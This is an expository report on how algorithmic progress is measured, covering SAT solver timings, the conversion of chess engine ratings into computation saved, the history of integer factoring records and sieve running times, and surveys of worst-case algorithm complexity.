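Full timing records give a better estimate of speedup than a single count of solved instances. If an old solver needs a time limit of 2,000 seconds per instance to solve 100 instances and a new one needs a limit of 200, the speedup at that count is tenfold. The ratio usually varies with the count, and it can't be calculated beyond the largest number of instances the old solver solves.

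### Competition times from 2007 to 2011

Grace worked from solving times instead of counts, using the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. The organisers replaced most of the problems each time. Out of 1,294 problems from industry or made by hand, she could compare 189 across two consecutive contests. For each one she divided the fastest time in the later contest by the fastest time in the earlier one. The organisers also generated random problems, never the same ones twice, so for 25 types of these she compared the 25th and 75th percentile of the best times. Converted to annual improvement factors, her averages are:

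| Problems | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handmade | 1.15 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| Random, 25th percentile | 1.06 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Random, 75th percentile | 1.30 | 1.83 | 1.40 |

Grace's summary gives 5–15% a year, lower than most of these figures. The first period is the cleaner measurement because the contest hardware stayed the same. In 2011 the organisers moved to newer processors with more memory, though she doubts this explains the whole increase.

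Her method of averaging also lowers the rate. She takes the arithmetic mean of the time ratios, whereas the solver comparisons for linear programming used the geometric mean. On the industrial and handmade problems, her ratios are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a few problems that took much longer to solve than before. If the ratios were spread exactly evenly, the arithmetic mean would be 0.5, which over two years is a speedup of 1.41-fold a year, and the geometric mean would be 0.37, which is 1.65-fold a year. Her averages also exclude problems that no entrant had solved in the earlier contest.

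Speedups were larger for harder problems. Solving became 1.10 times as fast each year for industrial and handmade problems that at first took less than a second, and 1.31 times as fast for those that took more than 100 seconds. Chance probably explains some of this difference, because a problem that took unusually long in one contest through bad luck will tend to take less time in the next, even if solvers haven't improved.

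Grace contrasts these results with solving times that João Marques-Silva, one of Grasp's developers, had selected to illustrate fast progress. One of his problems took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold speedup, or 5.6-fold a year. Most of the speedup came by 1996, when the problem took 0.11 seconds. Another problem remained unsolved after 3,000 seconds throughout the period. It isn't clear what hardware he used, so the rate of software improvement can't be calculated from these times.

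### Historical solvers on one computer

Biere and colleagues repaired 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, mostly competition winners, and ran them on the same type of computer from 2016. They used 2,000 problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Newer solvers generally finished more problems on all six sets, with some exceptions between neighbouring years. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when developers began to simplify formulas before the search.

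This is strong evidence against the claim they set out to rebut, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. They plot problems solved against time but don't report a speedup, so the study adds no annual rate. They acknowledge that they all take part in or organise the competitions and so have an interest in showing progress. Here too, some of the gains may come from tuning on published problems. The 2022 winner beat the 2021 winner on the 2021 problems, which its developers had been able to use, but ranked just behind it on the 2022 problems. Tuning is less likely to explain the gains on the 2002 set, which was two decades old by then.

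Progress on competition problems doesn't always carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a study of programs that call a SAT solver repeatedly while searching for the best solution to a problem. The study compared the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 with the much older MiniSat and found improvement on only two families of problems.

### Solvers rewritten by language models

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues had language-model agents rewrite SAT solvers, starting from five solvers from the 2024 competition. Over about 70 rounds, the agents planned changes, edited the code and received test results on the 2024 problems. The researchers supplied the initial rules and the checks for wrong answers, which caught several faulty versions.

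On the 2025 competition problems, the three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 instances. In the same tests, that year's official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The agents had no access to the 2025 problems, so the gain wasn't just from tuning to the test set. But the best version solved only 13 more instances than the winner, or 4%. The official results give the winner 327 instances and the runner-up 321, and Yu and colleagues attribute their own higher counts to hardware. The different hardware therefore added 7 to 10 instances, which suggests that a gain of 13 may correspond to a modest speedup.

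A large gain on one family of problems may not require a new algorithm. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) reports that, on one such family, adjusting the settings of Kissat, the 2020 competition winner, cut its penalty score from 2,230 to 487.

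## Chess engines: converting rating points into computation saved

Chess programs, or engines, have ratings instead of running times, so comparing chess with other fields requires converting rating points into computation. In the most direct test, better software reduced the computation needed to reach a given rating by about 1.5-fold a year from 2013 to 2021. Over 25 years, the rate could be anywhere from about 1.1-fold to 2-fold a year, because newer engines gain far more at modern computer speeds than at older ones.

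### Ratings and how an engine works

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64. Over 100 games, that could mean 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any predictions.

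In human chess, organisers move rating points from the loser to the winner after each game. A win between equally rated players moves half of a constant called K, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. Engine testers can instead play thousands of games and work out which rating difference, D, fits the score.

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies (search), then estimates who is winning in each position it reaches (evaluation). The number of positions grows quickly with depth. In an example from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a game with ten possible moves per turn requires looking at 10,000 positions to see four turns ahead and a million to see six. Pruning reduces the number of positions the engine has to examine. If it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees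 that a second move would let the opponent win its queen, it can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. Software progress can come from better pruning, more accurate evaluation or faster code.

### From points to computation

The conversion has three steps:

1. Play the new engine against the old one on the same hardware with the same thinking time, and record the rating gain G.
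2. Give one engine twice the computation, and record how many points P it gains.
3. Divide G by P to get the number of doublings that the new software is worth. The compute-equivalent gain is 2^(G/P).

The figures in this example come from *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021). Stockfish is a free engine that has been among the strongest for over a decade. On an independent rating list, version 13 (2021) was 379 points ahead of version 3 (2013). Version 3 gained 189 points when given eight times the computation, which is three doublings at 63 points each. The software improvement is therefore equivalent to about six doublings (379/63), or a compute-equivalent gain of about 65-fold.

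The answer is very sensitive to both inputs. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which match versions of Stockfish against each other, the gap is 631 points instead of 379.

| Points per doubling | Gain if the gap is 379 | Annual factor | Gain if the gap is 631 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 710 | 2.3 | 56,000 | 3.9 |
| 63 | 65 | 1.7 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 27 | 1.5 | 240 | 2.0 |

Hippke also measured the saving without converting rating points, by giving version 3 more time until it matched version 13. It needed 32 times the computation (range 30 to 35), or five doublings, which is a 1.54-fold improvement a year. This estimate is more trustworthy than any in the table, although he tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less. His figures aren't entirely consistent. If the first three doublings closed 189 of the 379 points, the last two must have closed the other 190, yet each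 further doubling normally adds fewer points.

Chess has no outside standard that could show which rating gap is right. A linear programming solver can prove that its solution is optimal, but nobody knows perfect play in chess except in endgames with few pieces, so strength is always relative to some set of opponents. Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and that small differences take tens of thousands of games to measure.

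### Slowing a modern engine down

How many rating points an engine gains from doubling its computation depends on how much computation it already has. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke played Stockfish 8, from 2016, against a copy of itself with half the time, then halved the time again, twelve times in all. The table groups his results.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
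|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

He began with only 100 games per step, so the result for each step could be off by tens of points. The overall pattern is still clear, and it appears in other engines too. In the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, one tester reports that the engine Komodo gained 107 points when its time per move rose from half a second to one second, but 81 points when it rose from two seconds to four. For a weaker engine, Gaviota, the gain levelled off at around 125 points per doubling.

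Draws explain part of the decline at the top. If two engines draw 90% of their games and the better one wins all the rest, it scores only 55%, a lead of 35 points. Longer thinking time produces more draws. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a draw rate of 31% for games with four minutes per 40 moves and 37% for games with 40 minutes. In *Doubling of time control*, forum members extrapolated Komodo's results and estimated that at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800 another doubling would gain nothing, because every game would be a draw. Draws also shrink the measured gap between old and new software, so taking G from fast games and P from slow ones will overstate the computation saved.

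Hippke's first experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated how old a computer could be and still play at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, a machine with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop PC from 1994, and that better software had cut the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude. He had matched computers by their general instruction speed. In 2021 he used measured Stockfish speeds on old processors instead, and the date moved to 1997. The PC engines in use at the time reached that level in about 2006. Both versions gave Stockfish the same amount of memory on every machine, which may be unrealistic for the oldest ones.

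### How much of the historical gain came from hardware

Grace found that the best engines gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. She attributes roughly half of this gain to hardware but calls the estimates very noisy. If software contributed 25 points a year and doubling computation adds 60 points, software progress was equivalent to multiplying computation by 1.33 each year. The multiplier would be 1.24 if a doubling added 80 points, and 1.54 if it added 40.

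Her evidence on how many rating points a doubling adds shows why the split is so uncertain. In 2008 the Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and engines gained 120 points on average. She allows about 30 points for the operating system and 30 to 60 for each doubling of the cores, which leaves between 0 and 30 for the doubled speed. People on chess forums commonly estimate that doubling the speed adds 60.

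Comparisons on equal hardware confirm that software improved. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated 2,892, and the later Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102. The best engine of 2013 with the same number of processors was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1. At 60 points per doubling of computation, that is a 19-fold gain, or 1.5-fold a year, but almost all of it came in one jump in 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds the same jump in the Swedish list, which is otherwise regular from 1984 to 2018. In that list, the jump equals about four years of normal progress, and some of it came from the list's new computers.

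Thompson and colleagues attribute much more of the improvement to hardware. Across 31 programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computation accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms.

This doesn't show that hardware produced 88% of the improvement, because better software and faster computers arrived together, and a regression that includes only computation attributes the effect of both to computation. Grace objects to an earlier estimate on similar grounds, since it would have required almost no software progress between 1978 and 1989. Thompson and colleagues respond to the general concern about causation by citing engineering experiments in which extra computing power improved results. Those experiments show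 that computation helps, but measuring how much it helps requires tests with the software held fixed.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of that value. In their data, computation grew by 38% (0.47 doublings) a year, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. At 73 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 34 of those points. At 60, which is close to what the Deep Blue team assumed when planning its machine, hardware accounts for 28. At 40, it accounts for 19, or about half of the total, as Grace estimated.

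### Better engines, or engines for bigger computers

Programmers write engines for the computers they have. A new engine might therefore beat an old one on a modern machine without being much better on an old one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an answer. He proposed two matches:

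- Run the old engine on its original hardware, and find how little computation the new engine needs to match it. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for.
- Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much computation the old engine needs to match it. This adds whatever the new engine gains from being suited to larger computers.

Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a 27th of the computation. The two factors are about equal, so adaptation matters little for these versions. However, the second factor comes from only ten games, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two.

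The conversion formula can greatly overestimate the computation saved when the rating gap is large. Hippke also tested Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s. On a modern processor, it lost 1,893 of 1,911 games to Stockfish 13 and drew the other 18, which puts it 941 points behind. Stockfish 13 needed 20,000 positions per move to match Rebel at 16 million positions per move, a factor of 800. At 60 points per doubling, the formula would have given a factor of about 50,000. The estimate is too high because Stockfish loses far more than 60 points each time its computation is halved once it becomes very slow.

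Neither of Christiano's matches has been run in full for Rebel and Stockfish, but Hippke's data allow rough estimates. On a 1994 Pentium, Rebel searched about 90,000 positions per move and was rated 2,415. Stockfish 8 had about the same rating when searching 17,000, a saving of only fivefold. Giving Rebel about 200 times the computation raised its rating by 274 points, or 36 per doubling. At that rate, it would need another 26 doublings to catch Stockfish 13 on modern hardware, and probably more, since returns diminish.

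| Level of play to match | Computation saved | Annual factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel on a 1994 PC | about 5-fold | 1.1 | Ratings from two lists |
| Rebel on a modern PC | 800-fold | 1.3 | Direct match |
| Stockfish 13 on a modern PC | tens of millions | 2.1 | Extrapolation |

The first row has an extra uncertainty because the two rating lists may not share a scale. An error of 200 points would change the fivefold figure by about a factor of two. Hippke also thinks programmers could gain a factor of a few by adapting Stockfish to old machines. All three rows count positions, but engines differ in how much computation they use per position. These errors are small next to the difference between 5 and tens of millions. Over 25 years, much of the measured software gain appears only at levels of play that old computers could not reach. Language models show a similar dependence on scale.

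One reader of Christiano's post objected that chess is a poor guide to other fields. People choose chess because it has a long, consistent record, which selects for slow and steady progress. In other fields a single paper has cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while in some almost all progress has come from hardware. Christiano agreed that board games attracted early work because there was an obvious way to start, but he thought the same was true of SAT solving and factoring. He knew of very few cases where a huge breakthrough came after people already cared about a problem, and he described machine learning as another slow accumulation of small tricks. The objection is a good reason not to treat the smoothness of chess progress as typical, but it is weaker against the average rate, since selecting for steadiness need not select for a high or low rate.

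### Neural-network evaluation and current versions

In August 2020 Stockfish gained an evaluation function called NNUE, a small neural network that replaces rules written by hand. Programmers first used NNUE in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Only part of the network needs recalculating after a typical move, so it runs well on an ordinary processor.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) reports a 60,000-game test of the new neural network evaluation against the old evaluation. The new version won 24,193 games, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, a score of 63%, which corresponds to a lead of 93 rating points. A second test, with longer games and eight processor threads, gave a lead of 89 points. If doubling the computation adds 80 points, a 93-point lead is worth 2.2 times the computation; if it adds 40, the lead is worth five times. Stockfish searches about half as many positions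 per second with the network, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* (2020), but the test already includes that slowdown because both sides had equal time. The full release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (2020).

These gains leave out the computation spent training the network, which learned from engine evaluations of millions of positions. Christiano wanted to exclude or at least measure such contributions, because they come partly from large computers and not only from programmers' ideas. Neural networks may also be poorly suited to old machines. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a larger network, needed about twice the computation of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium.

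Stockfish's developers put version 14 (2021) at least 400 points ahead of version 7 (2016), or 80 points a year. Taken at face value, that implies a twofold yearly saving in computation at 80 points per doubling and fourfold at 40, but matches between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate rating gaps. In announcing version 17 (2024), the developers claimed that it lets users analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality, or about 1.75-fold a year over roughly three years. This figure needs no conversion from rating points, but it applies to analysis on modern computers. Version 18 then added up to 46 points and version 19 (2026) up to 44, so each is equivalent to at most about 1.5 to 2.2 times the computation at 40 to 80 points per doubling.

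## Integer factoring: reading progress from record sizes and running-time formulas

Factoring has a long, well-documented series of records, but they show the size of the numbers factored, not the computation saved. The best comparison of old and new software on the same processors suggests that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year, but it covers only three or four years and a closely related problem. A rougher comparison for factoring itself, over ten years, gives an improvement of about 1.2-fold a year from hardware and software together.

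Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, such as 23 and 79 for 1,817. A computer can multiply two 125-digit primes almost instantly, but factoring a 250-digit product took one team about 2,700 years of processor time. The RSA cryptosystem, which dates from 1977, relies on this difference, because anyone who factors the public key can work out the private one. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) cites monitoring data in which 90% of the certificates that secure internet connections used RSA signatures in late 2019.

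Users of RSA therefore need to know how large a number an attacker could factor. In 1991, RSA Laboratories published a list of products of two primes and offered cash prizes for factoring some of them. Nadia Heninger, one of the record holders, says in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are needed to update the recommended key sizes. The list is also useful for studying progress because the company chose the numbers in advance, so nobody picked them to make progress look fast, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. None of the numbers has a special form that makes factoring easier. The record for numbers with such a form is 385 digits, compared with 270 for general numbers.

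### Two sieves

The quadratic sieve looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N, the number to factor. For N = 1,817 it works like this:

1. Square numbers just above the square root of N, and subtract N each time. This gives 43² − 1,817 = 32 and 47² − 1,817 = 392.
2. Keep the results that split entirely into small primes. If the limit is 7, then 32 = 2⁵ and 392 = 2³ × 7² qualify, but 44² − 1,817 = 119 = 7 × 17 does not.
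3. Find a set of results whose product is a square. Here 32 × 392 = 112².
4. Multiply the matching starting numbers, 43 × 47 = 2,021. Then 2,021² − 112² is a multiple of N, and it equals (2,021 − 112) × (2,021 + 112). The greatest common divisor of 1,909 and 1,817 is 23, which is a factor.

Sometimes step 4 gives only 1 or N, so the program tries another set. The sieve is a shortcut for step 2. Since 7 divides the results for 44 and 47, it also divides the result for every seventh number after each, so the program can mark those positions without dividing. For a large N, step 3 requires solving a huge system of equations, because every prime must appear an even number of times in the product.

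If N has 100 digits, the results in step 1 have about 50 digits or more, and very few of them split into small primes. The number field sieve replaces each result with two smaller numbers. It first chooses two polynomials linked through N. Each pair of whole numbers a and b gives one value from each polynomial, and the program keeps the pair if both values split into small primes. The remaining steps follow the same plan, with extra work to turn the values into squares.

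Boudot and colleagues used this method to factor RSA-240, a 240-digit number. Choosing the polynomials took 76 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Collecting 8.9 billion usable pairs took 794 core-years, and solving a system of equations with 282 million rows took 83.

### A gain that becomes a loss for small numbers

The main terms of the two running times are:

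quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

number field sieve: exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Both are heuristic, because they assume without proof that the values split into small primes about as often as random numbers of the same size do. At 100 digits, ln N is 230.3 and ln ln N is 5.44. At 250 digits, they are 575.6 and 6.36. The exponents are then:

| Digits in N | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Number field sieve is |
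|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.39 | 36.45 | 2.9 times slower |
| 124 | 40.2 | 40.2 | about equal |
| 250 | 60.49 | 54.89 | 270 times faster |

The last column is e raised to the difference between the exponents. The number field sieve is therefore much more efficient than the quadratic sieve for 250-digit numbers but less efficient for 100-digit ones. The methods appeared roughly ten years apart. Spread over ten years, the change multiplies efficiency by 1.75 a year at 250 digits and by 0.90 a year at 100. Surveys of many algorithms and studies of language models also find that gains depend on scale.

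The advance looks much smaller when measured in digits. With the computation needed to factor a 250-digit number using the number field sieve, the quadratic sieve could factor a number of about 211 digits, so a 270-fold gain in efficiency adds only about 39 digits.

These ratios are only illustrative, because the formulas leave out lower-order terms in the exponent. Boudot and colleagues warn that the missing terms can hide substantial speedups or slowdowns. If these terms changed the number field sieve's exponent at 250 digits by 5%, its running time would change about 16-fold, and the ratio of 270 could instead be 17 or more than 4,000.

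Timings from one desktop computer suggest that the real crossover is nearer 100 digits. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored the 100-digit RSA-100 in 93 minutes on a single thread with the program msieve, presumably using its default quadratic sieve. CADO-NFS, a number field sieve program, took just under 8 minutes on 12 threads, or about 96 thread-minutes. By this rough measure the two methods tie, although by the formulas the number field sieve should be three times slower. Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, claim state-of-the-art speed for numbers of around 100 digits with a quadratic sieve that runs on graphics processors.

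The formula is more accurate for comparing numbers of similar size factored by the same method, because most of the missing terms cancel. It predicts that RSA-250 needs 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240. Boudot and colleagues factored both with the same software, and RSA-250 took 2.8 times as many core-years.

Newer methods may eventually change this picture. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) says that the results on factoring algorithms Google Research published in November 2026 do not break RSA. Rumours in the same month credited an AI laboratory with a fast factoring method, but no laboratory has published one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the Anthropic paper that fed the speculation does not concern RSA. The comparison excludes quantum factoring, which needs a different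 kind of machine and so can't be timed against these methods on the same hardware.

### The records

Most challenge numbers are named for their length in decimal digits, but RSA-768 and RSA-896 are named for their length in bits. RSA-129 is older than the 1991 list and comes from a challenge *Scientific American* printed in 1977.

| Number | Digits | Completed | Computation used |
|---|---|---|---|
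| RSA-129 | 129 | April 1994 | about 1,600 volunteers' machines, over six months |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | almost 2,000 core-years (2.2 GHz Opteron) |
| RSA-240 | 240 | November 2019 | 953 core-years (2.1 GHz Xeon Gold) |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years (same Xeon) |
| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 | about 4,900 days on one graphics processor |
| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 | up to 2,048 graphics processors |

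The RSA-129 team used the quadratic sieve, and the teams behind the next four records used the number field sieve. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 at an estimated cost of $414,000. Sixteen days later, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, finished factoring RSA-896 with help from the company's model Claude. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), a weak source, gives the number of processors he used, but calculating the total computation also requires the running time.

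The record grew by 6.6 digits a year from RSA-129 to RSA-768, but by only 1.8 digits a year from RSA-768 to RSA-250. It stood still for more than six years after that, then rose by 20 digits within a month. None of these rates measures algorithmic progress alone, because records also depend on computer speed and spending. According to the running-time formula, a team that can factor a 250-digit number could factor one of about 275 digits by spending ten times as much, without better software or hardware.

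The slowdown in factoring records after 2009 makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was, because part of the slowdown came from using less computation. The RSA-240 team factored a harder number than the RSA-768 team with only about half as many core-years, on faster cores. The incentives had also changed, since RSA Laboratories ended its challenge in 2007.

In 2013, Grace found that the record size for factored integers had grown from around 20 digits in the 1970s by about 5.5 digits a year. Processor time per record had risen about 10,000-fold since 1990, even after a rough adjustment for processor speed. She would have preferred to know how large a number could be factored each year in a fixed amount of time, but the teams worked without time limits and used very different amounts of time.

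Grace therefore gives no algorithmic share for factoring and calls the contribution of hardware unclear. Her better-known estimate, that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, covers all the fields she studied. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats it "with low confidence". If the estimate refers to growth on a logarithmic scale, and hardware doubled every two years, then algorithms improved by a factor of 1.19 to 1.41 a year. Her factoring data can neither confirm nor rule out such a rate.

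### Old and new software on the same processors

Boudot and colleagues provide a better test, although it concerns discrete logarithms rather than factoring. A discrete logarithm is the power x to which a given number must be raised to leave a given remainder after division by a prime. For example, x = 3 solves the problem of finding a power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 7. Variants of the number field sieve solve both problems, and their slowest step, collecting usable pairs, is similar.

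In 2016 another team had solved a discrete logarithm problem for a 768-bit prime. Collecting the pairs took them about 4,000 core-years. In 2019 Boudot and colleagues solved one for a 795-bit prime, and then tested their program on processors identical to the earlier team's. On those processors, they estimate, the same step would have taken about 3,100 core-years. The formula makes the larger problem about 2.25 times as hard, so the software gain is:

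4,000 × 2.25 / 3,100 ≈ 2.9

That is 1.43-fold a year over three years, or 1.31-fold a year over four. The same step took 2,400 core-years on the newer processors that Boudot and colleagues mainly used, so each newer core was only about 1.3 times as fast as an older one.

Much of the 2.9 comes from the formula's adjustment, since the measured times alone give a ratio of only 1.3. The adjustment is probably about right, because the formula predicted the increase in running time from RSA-240 to RSA-250 well. The new team also didn't just move work into other steps, which took about 1,300 core-years in the older computation and 777 in the newer one, though on faster cores.

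The gain came from careful tuning and from ideas that specialists already knew. Programs divide the search into batches, and in each batch a chosen prime is certain to divide one of the values. Boudot and colleagues used products of two smaller primes instead, which kept the final system of equations small. They also tested many values at once against the product of all the small primes, which let them skip part of the sieving. Some of the measured progress therefore came from putting older theory into working software, as with the CPLEX release of 1998.

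The discrete logarithm rate may be too high for factoring, because the RSA-240 computation didn't use the products of two primes that had helped greatly with discrete logarithms. The factoring records allow a rough check. By the formula, RSA-240 is about 2.2 times as hard as RSA-768, so at the efficiency of 2009 it would have taken about 4,400 core-years. It took 953, so efficiency rose 4.7-fold in ten years, or 1.17-fold a year. Part of that gain came from faster cores, so the software's share should be lower. Boudot and colleagues consider a comparison with RSA-768 very limited in meaning because the hardware was so different, but it still gives a reason not to extend the discrete logarithm rate over a whole decade.

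### Graphics processors and the 2026 records

For RSA-260, Lu adapted CADO-NFS to graphics processors without using a new factoring algorithm. He estimates that this made the sieving about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known method. If that method is the software and hardware used for the RSA-250 record, the cost fell by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but this rate reflects both new chips and new code.

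By the formula, RSA-260 should need about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, or roughly 7,000 core-years with the 2020 software and processors. Lu used 13.4 years of graphics-processor time, so each graphics processor did the work of about 500 of the older cores. As with linear programming on graphics processors, only tests on the same machine could show how much of the gain came from new code and how much from new chips, but Lu's code may not run on ordinary processors.

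The records also leave out how much labour they took. Root.cz reported that Cognition's coding agent Devin helped Lu write and tune the code, but Scientific American reported that he seemingly used no AI and noted conflicting accounts. If agents make this kind of tuning easy, old algorithms may get faster without new mathematics.

*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind improved a method for a different task, factoring many keys of the same length together. For 1,024-bit keys, the improved method cuts the average work needed to factor each additional key about 30-fold compared with earlier techniques. That could matter to an attacker with many targets, but the record series tracks the factoring of single numbers, for which this is not a 30-fold gain.

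## Surveys of many algorithms: worst-case step counts

Across 110 textbook computing problems, the median problem's algorithms improved by a factor of 1.06 to 1.28 a year, depending on input size. Algorithms for about half of the problems improved very little, while those for one in seven improved more than elevenfold a year. Sherry and Thompson calculated these rates from worst-case step counts, which leave out much of what made practical solvers faster.

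A survey of many algorithms is useful because progress in a single field can be misleading. The 2010 report to the US President based its claim about algorithms on linear programming, which Sherry and Thompson object may not be typical. In their own data, algorithms for one problem became a trillion times as efficient within five years for inputs of a million items, while algorithms for building self-balancing trees, which keep data in sorted order, improved less than hardware did.

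### Grace's six fields

Grace's 2013 report, which she calls "a collection of first glances", covers six fields: SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulation, operations research (linear and integer programming, and scheduling) and machine learning. She chose areas where improvement is easy to measure, and she expects this to overstate progress, since easily measured qualities may improve faster than others.

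She concludes that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, which means algorithms account for roughly a third to a half of all progress. Go programs, for example, gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, and hardware explains around half of that. Hardware also explains about half of the improvement in physics simulations, but people had selected those examples after the fact to show what better software could do.

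Some of her fields fall well outside the 50 to 100% range. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, mixed-integer solvers that doubled in speed every year gained 200% as much as hardware on a logarithmic scale, and SAT solvers that improved by 5 to 15% a year gained 14 to 40% as much. In machine learning, she recorded accuracy on tasks such as transcription, translation and vision, which doesn't show how much computation better algorithms saved. Her range is best treated as a rough central estimate for a few convenient fields.

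### How Sherry and Thompson chose and measured problems

Sherry and Thompson selected problems that a textbook treated as important and at least one research paper addressed, regardless of how much progress had been made on them. To choose the textbooks, they looked at the courses in 20 leading computer science programmes, kept 11 widely taught subjects, and picked one textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They grouped the algorithms that solve each problem into a family. The comparison sorting family, for example, has 18 members, including bubble sort and merge sort. They traced the histories of all 113 families through 1,137 research papers.

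They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer. This rules out chess engines, since nobody can verify the best move in most positions. It also rules out algorithms for tasks such as finding edges in a photograph, where the answer is imprecise even in theory.

Sherry and Thompson measure worst-case complexity, which is how the number of steps grows with the input size n on the hardest input of that size. For a matrix, n is the number of entries, so n = 1 million means 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. They keep only the fastest-growing term and drop its constant multiplier. A simple sorting method might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 file names, but they treat it as n², or a million steps. A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case complexity of its family. The yearly improvement is F^(1/t) − 1, where F is the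 ratio of old steps to new steps and t is the number of years. If the old and new algorithms both take exponential time, they record no improvement, however large the ratio, because neither algorithm could finish a large problem.

### Maximum subarray: from n³ steps to n

The maximum subarray problem asks which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest total. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the best run is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5. Researchers went from the slowest method below to the fastest in five years:

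- In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed the problem with a brute-force solution that adds up every run separately. There are about n²/2 runs with up to n numbers each, so the steps grow as n³.
- Grenander soon reduced this to n². A program can do so by keeping a running total, so that extending a run by one number takes one addition.
- In 1978 Shamos split the list in half. The best run lies in the left half, in the right half or across the middle, and the program splits each half again in the same way. This takes about n log n steps.
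- In 1982 Kadane found a method that reads the list once. The best run ending at each number either extends the best run ending just before it or starts afresh. In the example, the totals of these runs are 3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1 and 1, and the largest is 5. This takes about n steps.

For a million numbers, the number of steps falls from 10^18 to 10^12, then to about 2 × 10^7 and finally to 10^6. At a billion steps a second, the first method would take 32 years and the last would take a thousandth of a second.

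The total gain is n³/n, or n², which is a trillion at n = 1 million. The annual improvement factor depends on the years over which a researcher spreads that gain:

| Averaging period | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982, first to last improvement | 16 | 251 | 3,981 |
| 1977–2019, first algorithm to the end of the data | 1.39 | 1.93 | 2.68 |
| 1940–2019, the whole period of the survey | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.69 |
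| 1982–2019, after the last improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sherry and Thompson don't state where t ends, but they probably use the longer period from the first algorithm. They attribute all rates above 1,000% a year to problems that escaped exponential time, but averaging over five years would give maximum subarray, which never took exponential time, a rate of 25,000% a year. A follow-up from the same group, *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), defines t as the years since a problem's first algorithm.

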